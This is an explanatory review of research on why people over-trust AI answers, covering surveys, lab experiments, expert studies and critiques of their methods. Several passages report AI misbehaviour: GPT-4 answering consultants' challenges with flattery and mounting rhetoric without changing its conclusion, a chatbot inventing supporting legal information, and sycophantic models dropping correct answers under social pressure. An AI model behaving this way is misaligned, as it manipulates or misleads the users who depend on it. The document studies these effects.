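People reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI halved the odds that they would report it, so a 60% chance would fall to about 43%. An extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task unaided would instead raise a 60% chance to about 66%, and an extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output would raise it to about 67%. The evidence for these two increases is weaker than the evidence for the fall.

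Lee and colleagues also asked people to explain in their own words why they had or hadn't thought critically. Many of the reasons they gave for not doing so match part of the cost-benefit rule.

| Part of the rule | Reason for not thinking critically | People who gave it (of 319) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Not enough time | 44 |
| Error rate | Trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| Chance of catching an error | Hard to inspect the answer, for example through lack of knowledge | 58 |
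| Loss | The task was trivial | 55 |
| Loss | Checking wasn't part of their job | 11 |

A sales representative, for instance, used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to think about the results. A marketing worker left verification to another part of the team. By contrast, a pharmacist who used ChatGPT to help write professional training records double-checked them because a mistake might lead to suspension. People gave these reasons after the fact and may have chosen ones that sounded sensible, so the table only modestly supports the cost-benefit account.

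The survey also suggests that AI changes what people think about. Lee and colleagues asked whether six mental activities had taken more or less effort with AI than without it. The activities came from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification teachers use, and range from recalling facts to evaluating the quality of work. Most ratings for each activity were "less effort" or "much less effort". Evaluation had the smallest majority, at 55%, and was the activity that most often took more effort (about 16% of ratings, compared with around 5% or less for the others).

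In their comments, people said they spent less time gathering information and producing work, and more time verifying information and directing the AI. Lee and colleagues call this a shift from task execution to "stewardship". It makes checking a larger part of the job, even if people do less thinking overall. One lawyer said that ChatGPT tended to invent information that supported whatever point the user was making, so checking its account of the law took valuable time.

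All these results are self-reported. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused less effort on a task with less effort in critical thinking, often when they were happy with the AI's answer. Someone who reported less effort could have thought just as hard but had help, or could have thought less. The researchers also didn't measure whether the AI's output was right, so the survey can't show how often people relied on it too much.

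Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Someone who checks an AI's work and finds mistakes will probably lose confidence in it, which would produce the same association. The study's participants were mostly young (72% were under 35) and regular users of AI.

Self-confidence makes people more willing to disagree with an AI, but that only helps if their confidence is justified. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier experiments with non-generative AI systems. In one experiment on chess, people's reliance on the AI depended on their confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI. In another, people who were bad at a logical reasoning task tended to overrate themselves and therefore relied on the AI too little.

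### Answers that read well

Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, as when a reader realises they haven't understood a paragraph and rereads it. Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that using generative AI requires a lot of it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a contract has to judge whether the contract is sound and whether they would recognise an unsound one.

Psychologists distinguish two ways such self-judgements can be accurate. A person has good calibration if their average confidence matches their success rate, for example if they are 70% confident on average and right 70% of the time. They have good resolution if they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Checking depends especially on resolution, because a person who feels 70% sure of every answer cannot tell which ones to check.

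Tankelevitch and colleagues think generative AI may distort these judgements through processing fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in. People use this feeling as a rough sign that they have understood something and can stop thinking. In earlier experiments, people were more likely to judge an answer correct if it appeared sooner after the question. When an online search returned information faster, people became more confident that they would remember it, although speed has no obvious connection with memory.

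A chatbot produces polished text in seconds, which could give users misplaced confidence in both the answer and their own ability to judge it. Users who feel sure they would spot any problem in a quick skim will not check further.

Length could also make people check less. A chatbot can write a ten-page report as easily as a paragraph, but the report takes much longer to check. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite research by Ackerman on reasoning problems, in which the longer people spent on a problem, the less sure they were of the answers they settled for, even when they could say "I don't know". People checking a long AI document might similarly lower their standards as they go on.

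When Tankelevitch and colleagues wrote this, they were arguing mostly by analogy, and they called for experiments on whether the speed and fluency of AI output affect how carefully people evaluate it. There is now some direct evidence on the effect of length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Smyth and colleagues (2024) showed people LLM answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the LLM's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

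An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that this misplaced confidence affects what people do. As *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises it, LLM explanations made people rely more on the LLM's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. In the mazes, highlighting the AI's route either reduced overreliance or left it about the same. This is probably because the highlighted route exposed the AI's mistakes, while a chatbot can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

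The effect may not be limited to AI-written prose, because having any relevant material to read may be enough to make people feel that they have checked. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, with or without help. Those without help had low confidence. Those who saw an LLM's explanation, retrieved evidence or both were fairly confident even when they were wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who saw only an explanation were less confident than people who saw retrieved evidence.

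The experiment on judging claims also found little connection between how long people took and how accurate they were. Together, these experiments support the idea that explanations, especially long ones, make people more confident in an AI's answers. It is plausible, but still an inference, that this confidence leads people to check less.

### Giving up sooner after using AI

Using AI might also make people less willing to work at the next problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments to test this, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

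In the first experiment, people worked on 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems unaided. The control group never had the AI. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

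The second experiment repeated this with several improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes, including the part with the AI. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
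|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had just used AI solved fewer problems than people who hadn't. They also skipped more problems, but in the second and largest experiment that difference could be due to chance.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more people with weak maths skills probably remained in the AI group. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from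 17 percentage points to 6.

Practice could explain part of the remaining gap. Before the final three problems, the control group had worked through 11 on their own, seeing the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had just asked the AI for answers. So the control group may have improved more, without the AI group getting worse.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that doesn't depend on ability, because a wrong answer carried no penalty. But people are also more likely to skip a problem they find harder, so skipping could also depend on how much practice they had. Some people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed to lose a useful tool without warning.

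How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers directly. These people solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the test at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task to begin with.

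Liu and colleagues suggest two ways AI could reduce persistence. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that a problem should take seconds, so working through one feels like more effort than it used to. They may also miss the chance to find out what they can do alone, and give up on problems they could have solved. The experiments didn't test either idea. Beck and colleagues cite a related finding by Wu and colleagues that people who had worked with an AI felt less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone.

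The connection with checking is indirect. Liu and colleagues measured whether people would work on a new problem without AI, and nobody had to catch an AI's mistake, because the AI had the correct solutions. A person who won't work through a fraction problem may also be unwilling to check an AI's answer, since checking often means redoing part of the task. An experiment could test this by making the AI's last few answers wrong instead of taking the AI away.

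### Less effort or less skill?

Putting less effort into one task is different from losing the ability to do it, but news coverage has sometimes confused the two. The survey by Lee and colleagues asked people about particular tasks and didn't test anyone's skills, so it couldn't show that trusting AI was weakening people's critical thinking. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025), an article on the news site Futurism, still presented the survey as evidence of such a decline.

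Lee and colleagues raise the risk of a lasting loss of skill. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating routine work deprives people of the practice they need to handle the unusual cases that the machine can't. By the same reasoning, people who skip checking on everyday tasks may be bad at it when a task is important. This worry is reasonable, but the survey has no evidence for or against it.

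The experiments by Liu and colleagues go a little further, because they show that people perform worse once they no longer have the AI. But everyone took the final test immediately. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or build up with daily use.

A much-publicised 2025 study from the MIT Media Lab, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues, recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no tool. Chatbot users showed weaker connections between brain regions. Welzel and Vincent call the study large-scale and take it to suggest that AI immediately reduces mental effort. Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples, which seems fairer. It had 54 participants, and only 18 returned for the final session, in which chatbot users wrote without the chatbot and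 people who had used no tool tried it. A chatbot also does part of the work of writing an essay, so we would expect less brain activity during the task even if using the chatbot did no lasting harm.

Better evidence of longer-lasting effects comes from education. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor rather than just give answers partly prevented this. In another randomised trial, by Barcaui, undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework remembered less of the material later. These students were still learning, so the results suggest that AI can stop people from acquiring skills or knowledge. They don't show that people lose skills they already have.

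For experienced workers, Liu and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. It raised the possibility that using AI had made the doctors less skilled at working without it. That AI marked possible growths on video and wasn't generative. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics might explain the result.

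## Why do people who doubt an AI answer still give way?

People can check an AI's answer, doubt it, and still accept it. Doubting is private and easy, but rejecting the answer means trusting one's own judgement over a system that may have just produced a page of reasons, or when two other AIs have given the same answer. Some researchers also think people are lenient with computers out of something like politeness.

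### Manners towards computers

In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University published an experiment on whether people are polite to computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure. A desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them with 12 questions and then praised its own teaching. Some students used the same computer to rate its performance, and others used an identical one in the next room.

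People usually judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does. The students did the same with the computer that had taught them, rating it 5.6 on average when they answered on it and 4.5 when they answered on the other computer. A third group, who answered on paper, were also less positive, according to *Mobile Health Interventions*. In interviews afterwards, the students denied having been polite.

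Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves built such findings into a theory called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). According to the theory, people apply social rules to machines automatically, without consciously believing that the machine is like a person, and experience with computers makes no difference. If that is right, contradicting a chatbot might feel slightly rude. But the 1994 experiment had only 10 students in each group, and it measured how kindly they rated a computer, not whether they would submit an answer they thought was wrong.

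Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university. Those who stayed at the same computer and those who changed computers both gave an average rating of 5.7. A sample of this size would probably have revealed a medium-sized effect, but could have missed a small one. Heyselaar also mentions that people used to cloud services may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. Both averages are close to the polite group's in 1994, so the ratings can't rule out that explanation.

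Heyselaar prefers the explanation that people treat a machine socially only while it is new to them. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to robots in 2021. A 2003 experiment with a text chatbot doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also found no effect, even though chatbots must still have been new to most people.

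The failed replication may not apply to today's chatbots. Both teams made the desktop computer as impersonal as they could. It called itself "this computer", never "I", and showed no emotion, whereas a chatbot speaks in the first person, apologises and compliments the user. Robots are also more humanlike than a desktop computer, and experiments with them have had mixed results. Several used the psychologist Solomon Asch's method, in which a person answers an easy visual question after everyone else has given the same wrong answer. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) notes that Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to a group of robots, while Salomons and colleagues, using a different version of the task, did.

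Politeness may keep people from challenging an AI, but there is little direct evidence that it leads them to accept answers they doubt when they are alone.

### Arguing with a chatbot

People who challenge a chatbot may get a persuasive reply. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied such exchanges at the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes the study, in which 72 of the firm's employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and coded the persuasive moves in GPT-4's replies.

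Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports that the consultants made 132 challenges, where a challenge could mean checking a fact, pointing out an inconsistency or openly disagreeing. If this count and the number of prompts cover the same conversations, they made about one challenge for every 33 prompts.

Accounts of the study differ on how many people took part. Skills4Good AI and Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, give 244 consultants instead of 72. Probably 244 did the task and 72 of them challenged the AI, since Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate its output. If so, about 70% never challenged it.

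When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances that it was making an effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. GPT-4 answered further questions with a wider mix of arguments and appeals.

The researchers sorted these moves into Aristotle's three kinds of rhetorical appeal. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included showing calculations, apologising for an error while treating it as minor, and suggesting that the consultant had failed to supply the data. Appeals to logic (logos) included precise-looking figures and comparisons that favoured the original conclusion. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included echoing the consultant's wording, telling them they were right, and describing the task as something "we" were doing.

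Kellogg and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing", but their logs can't show whether it persuaded the consultants, because they record only what was typed. Randazzo told Walsh that a user might be persuaded "or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, and the transcript would often look the same in both cases. The study also had no comparison group whose chatbot answered challenges neutrally, so we can't tell from it whether the rhetoric changed anyone's recommendation.

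Another problem is how the study classified GPT-4's replies. A consultant who asks GPT-4 to justify a figure is asking for supporting material, so providing it isn't manipulative in itself. If apologies, calculations and agreement all count as persuasion, almost any reply except a plain retraction would count too. Skills4Good AI reports that the pattern held in all 132 cases, but that may reflect how broad the categories were as much as how GPT-4 behaved. The study also covers only one business case and a 2023 model.

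*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gives better evidence that argument works. Students who talked with the AI gave up right answers at least twice as often as those who saw one-line advice. But that AI had instructions to be persuasive, and as far as the published accounts indicate, GPT-4 had no such instructions in the consultants' case.

Arguing with a chatbot can also wear people down without convincing them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes GPT-4 flooding users with data and analysis they hadn't requested. A consultant who questions one figure may receive ten more to check. Each challenge then adds work, so someone with a deadline has a reason to stop even if they still think the answer is wrong.

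### When the chatbot backs down

Chatbots can also abandon a correct answer because a user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, a term that also covers flattery and agreeing with a user's opinions. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) cites 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues on models that put agreeing with a social signal ahead of accuracy.

Some newer experiments test how models respond to others' answers instead of a user's objection. De Marzo and colleagues ran Asch's experiment with AI agents in place of people. In PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo says the agents answer almost perfectly alone but become "highly susceptible once a group disagrees with them". They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if the researchers described the others as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* also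 reports that, on questions with two possible answers, models gave more weight to answers labelled as coming from human experts than to those labelled as coming from other LLMs.

These experiments suggest that a user who claims to be an expert could sway a model more than a user who doesn't, whether or not the user is right. They don't show how often a chatbot would drop a right answer because one user typed "are you sure?".

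If a chatbot is stubborn or sycophantic, its reaction to a challenge is poor evidence of whether its answer was right. Suppose three chatbots are each right 80% of the time, and a user challenges every answer.

| Chatbot | Keeps its right answers | Keeps its wrong answers | Chance the first answer was right if it keeps it | Chance the first answer was right if it backs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
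| Stubborn | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Sycophantic | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Discerning | 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |

With the first two chatbots, the user knows no more after the challenge than before. The third chatbot keeps a right answer on 72 of every 100 questions and a wrong one on 6, so an answer it keeps after a challenge has a 92% chance (72/78) of being right. How much a user learns from a challenge depends on the difference between how often the chatbot keeps right answers and how often it keeps wrong ones, and users rarely know either figure.

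A single reply can also look like both persuasion and backing down. In the consultants' study, the researchers coded GPT-4's reply "You are correct in your assessment" as an appeal to emotion. Researchers studying sycophancy might have counted it as backing down. A user who reads it may think they have won the argument and miss that the recommendation hasn't changed.

### Written reasons for a rejection

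People may also give way without any back-and-forth if the AI gives reasons with its answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025) with MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for social entrepreneurs. They asked 228 people to screen 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on fair access to healthcare and decide which should go on to the next round.

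GPT-4 had assessed every entry against five criteria. Three were mostly factual, such as whether the entrants had at least built a prototype. The other two required judgement, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation alone, and its recommendation with a written rationale. An on-screen timer counted down two and a half minutes for each entry, which left little time to check a rationale against the entry itself.

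The table shows how often screeners made the decision that GPT-4 recommended. In the first column they hadn't seen the recommendation, so any agreement was coincidental.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Not shown | Shown alone | Shown with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject on criteria needing judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

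The rationale made a clear difference only in the last row. About three quarters of screeners would have passed these entries on their own, but more than half rejected them when given a recommendation and rationale. So the effect was largest where screeners' judgement differed most from the AI's and where nobody could easily look up who was right.

Those figures show that people deferred to the AI, but not that they made mistakes, because rejecting a weak entry is the right decision. A 2026 revision of the paper compares their decisions with those of an expert panel. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the revision's finding that rationales led people to follow recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives" (entries that screeners rejected but the experts would have advanced). Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*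 adds that the panel had four members, and that the rationales also reduced the opposite error, advancing entries the experts would have rejected.

That pattern suggests that the rationales made people stricter without making them better at telling good entries from bad. GPT-4 was also strict because Lane and colleagues set its pass mark to reject more than half the entries, as the organisers wanted. It passed 20 of the 48 (42%), while screeners who worked alone passed 68%. A persuasive rationale from a lenient AI might have made people too lenient, though Okoone attributes the lopsided effect partly to people's tendency to give negative information more weight.

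Successive versions of the paper differ on whether AI with a rationale was better than no AI. The team's conference abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that people with either kind of AI help outperformed people working alone. In the 2026 revision, as Wright quotes it, only the recommendation without a rationale improved decisions. Both versions report that adding a rationale made people more compliant without improving their decisions. Wright and Okoone wrongly describe all 228 screeners as experienced; 156 were non-experts, mainly business undergraduates.

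It is harder to tell whether the screeners had doubts and suppressed them, because they saw the recommendation before deciding and nobody recorded their opinions beforehand. The revised paper concludes that rationales "suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". If that is right, the screeners gave way partly because they didn't check the entry closely enough to form a real objection.

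Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks as a rough measure of engagement with an entry. When GPT-4 gave a factual reason for rejection, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. When it recommended rejection on grounds of judgement without saying why, screeners who clicked more were more likely to reject the entry. Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners looked for a reason themselves when GPT-4 gave none, and felt less need to look when it gave one. That is plausible, but people who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view.

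An experiment with medical students found a similar effect in a field where answers are more clearly right or wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, had 257 students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions and paid them for accuracy. Explanations of the AI's advice raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, explanations would help overall as long as the AI was right more than about 52% of the time, and would add about 2.5 points if it was right 80% of the time. So explanations can improve decisions on average and still lead people to drop their objections when the AI is wrong.

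### When several AIs agree

A person who doubts one AI's answer may ask another. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond when the second AI agrees with the first. In its first study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer.

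The AI advisers were only partly generative. Each prediction came from a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions, and each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o turned the tree's main reasons into a short explanation. Participants had to identify the factors in each AI's explanation before continuing, so they can't have overlooked its reasoning.

The table shows what people did when they disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel. The first two columns of figures show how often people who started out right gave up their answer, which is the stricter definition of overreliance. The last two show how often people who started out wrong accepted the panel's right answer.

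| Prediction | Gave up right answer: AIs unanimous | Gave up right answer: AIs split 2–1 | Accepted right answer: AIs unanimous | Accepted right answer: AIs split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

When the AIs were unanimous, people gave up right answers about twice as often as when one AI dissented, but they also accepted more right answers, and the net gain was small. When people had initially disagreed with the panel, their final answers were right 53% to 57% of the time if it was unanimous and 47% to 51% if it was split. Only the difference for income was clearly larger than chance would explain.

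The pattern was similar with five AIs. A single dissenter clearly reduced how often people switched to the majority's answer on reoffending (from 67% to 38%) and dating (from 65% to 42%), but not on income. When the AIs split three to two, people switched even less often, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. Some participants found the disagreement confusing. People made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one on income and dating, but five brought no further improvement.

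The researchers didn't randomly assign which cases got a unanimous panel and which got a split one. Three decision trees are more likely to agree about a clear-cut case than a borderline one, and people's mistakes on clear-cut cases may have been easier to correct. Some of the difference between the columns could therefore come from the cases rather than the AIs' agreement.

Following a unanimous panel can also be sensible. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three will be right on 34.3% of yes/no questions and all wrong on 2.7%. A unanimous answer is then right 34.3/37.0, or 93%, of the time. But if all three always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. The trees in the experiment had learned from the same 500 examples, so they shared some of their mistakes. Different chatbots may have learned from much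 of the same text, and users can't easily tell how independent their answers are.

### Persuaded or just going along?

Tsuchiya and Baba think some people believed the panel's answer when they switched to it and others merely complied. Most of their evidence points towards belief.

Participants reported feeling little pressure from the AIs, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. They also became more confident after seeing a unanimous panel and less confident after seeing a split one, which is easier to explain if they treated agreement as evidence than if they felt pressured. But the confidence ratings cover every case, including those where the AIs confirmed what the person already thought, so they don't show how confident people felt about the answers they had switched to.

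The researchers checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AIs more intelligent than themselves, switched more often. Of the 18 correlations they calculated across the tasks and panel sizes, three were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so this is weak evidence of a link. Only one of the three involved pressure, and it came from people predicting reoffending with five AIs.

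Participants' comments are more informative. One participant, after AIs had repeatedly disagreed with them, wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Another treated the advice as a vote and changed their answer when outvoted. But a participant in the dating task wrote, "I felt I had to go along", which sounds like compliance.

People in this experiment seem to have given way mainly because they thought the AIs were more likely to be right. That may not hold elsewhere, because participants worked alone and anonymously and had nothing to lose by disagreeing with a decision tree. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't ask them afterwards which of their new answers they believed, and neither the screening experiment nor the published accounts of the consultants' study report such a check.

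In Tsuchiya and Baba's second study, 88 new participants got advice from panels of three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. A separate check found that people saw these advisers as more humanlike. Participants switched to the majority's answer about as often as people had with plain AIs, and their decisions were about as accurate. This suggests that politeness doesn't explain much of the deference, because if it did, the faces and names should have increased it. A few participants may have reacted differently. On the income task, those who felt more pressure from the humanlike panel switched more often, and one participant complained that "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy".

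## Do expertise and real stakes protect people?

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers doing an unfamiliar task, with little to lose if they got it wrong. Doctors and lawyers who use AI at work know more about their tasks and have more to lose. Trained people seem to follow wrong advice less often, though they may also reject more of the right advice. The effect of real stakes is harder to establish, because researchers can seldom plant errors in real work, and records of that work seldom show which of the AI's answers were wrong.

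### Cadets, pathologists and tutors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public sample had attended university and was 25 or younger. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The algorithm was a simulated predictive model, and the researchers chose at random whether its advice was right.

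Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice on the easier images 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The unadjusted figures are 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all the easier trials with algorithmic advice, including those where the advice was right.

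Even 18.2% is far below the 80% from the puzzle experiments, partly because Kahn and colleagues counted only people who switched to the wrong answer, as the stricter definition of overreliance requires.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets' military education and training with AI made the difference, but they say they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in an untimed practice round. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images give only a rough measure of skill.

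There is some evidence that cadets were more selective as well as more stubborn. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public changed theirs about equally often with either description (11.7% and 11.4%). The descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to them didn't help in the experiment, though it would usually be sensible elsewhere.

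Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to believe as a measure of underreliance, because only about half the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who had already given the correct answer. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice better, but it provides little evidence about how well they used correct advice.

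The cadets were students who got the same small amount of course credit however well they did. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology staff. Most were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with help from an image-detection system, a predictive model that was accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

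The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 judgements (7%), participants abandoned a right answer for a wrong one that agreed with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues call this the rate of automation bias, and note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. But the 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared with the overreliance rates in other experiments. If the AI had been wrong in a quarter of the judgements, the 38 cases would be 27% of the judgements where it was wrong.

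Participants also followed the AI from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times, compared with 38 harmful changes, so switching to the AI's side of the 25% line did slightly more harm than good. But the AI improved the estimates overall, reducing the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. The AI also may not have caused all 38 harmful changes. Some people would probably have given a different estimate two weeks later anyway, and nobody repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

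Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Harmful changes were equally common with and without it, at 19 of 280 judgements each. The resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (28 percentage points on average, compared with 19), but with so few cases this difference could be chance. There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more overall under time pressure, with average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

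More experienced staff relied on the AI less. The researchers sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 from each band to the next. Only two people were in the lowest band. The reliance scale also doesn't distinguish between good and bad advice, so the result doesn't show that experienced staff were better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

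Of these three comparisons, only the one with tutors used generative AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise mentions something specific, such as the student's effort, instead of just "good job". GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not, sometimes with an explanation, and the researchers made sure that 80% of the labels shown were correct.

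Chen and colleagues report that tutors averaged 66.0% overreliance and 19.5% underreliance, while the online participants averaged 74.4% and 13.1%. These averages include a round in which nobody saw GPT-4's labels. The table separates that round from the four rounds with AI.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Online participants, no AI | Online participants, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors where GPT-4 was wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
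| Errors where GPT-4 was right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| Correct overall | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

GPT-4's wrong labels raised the tutors' error rate by 18 percentage points and the online participants' by 26, so the tutors were harder to mislead. But the tutors also rejected more of the right labels, and because right labels were four times as common, they were less accurate overall than the online participants. Either group would have been more accurate, at 80%, if it had always agreed with GPT-4.

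Despite their professional training, the tutors did no better at this task than the online participants when neither group had AI. Their average age was 22, and some may have had little experience. They seem to have been more willing to overrule the AI but not much better at choosing when to do so. The experiment is therefore a poor test of real expertise, though it is a reasonable test of what happens when people think of themselves as experts.

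### Do laboratory participants try hard enough?

Volunteers in experiments may follow bad advice because they don't care about the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) raised this possibility in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, which reviews experiments on explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for a recommendation or information about how they work. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four didn't. Most of these studies tested systems that made recommendations about data, not chatbots.

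The studies differed in who took part and what they had to do.

| Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|
| Online workers, on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise | Five studies found automation bias |
| Experts, on tasks unlike their own work | Two studies found automation bias |
| Experts, on their own kind of task | Three studies found much weaker evidence of it, and four found little or none |

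(The studies with automation bias add up to ten here instead of nine, because the survey's own counts don't quite match.)

Some studies asked online workers to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that these workers want to finish as many tasks as possible, and that people with no reason to care about a task often do the bare minimum. They suggest that a lack of incentive to review the AI's advice properly could explain much of the automation bias found in earlier research.

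That is plausible, and it might explain why the public did so badly in the aircraft experiment's practice round. But the studies also differed in other ways. Experts know more about the subject, so they may catch mistakes that even a motivated amateur would miss. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something, such as reoffending, and Ziadeh and Knoche acknowledge that the difficulty of prediction can increase reliance on AI. There are too few studies to separate these explanations reliably.

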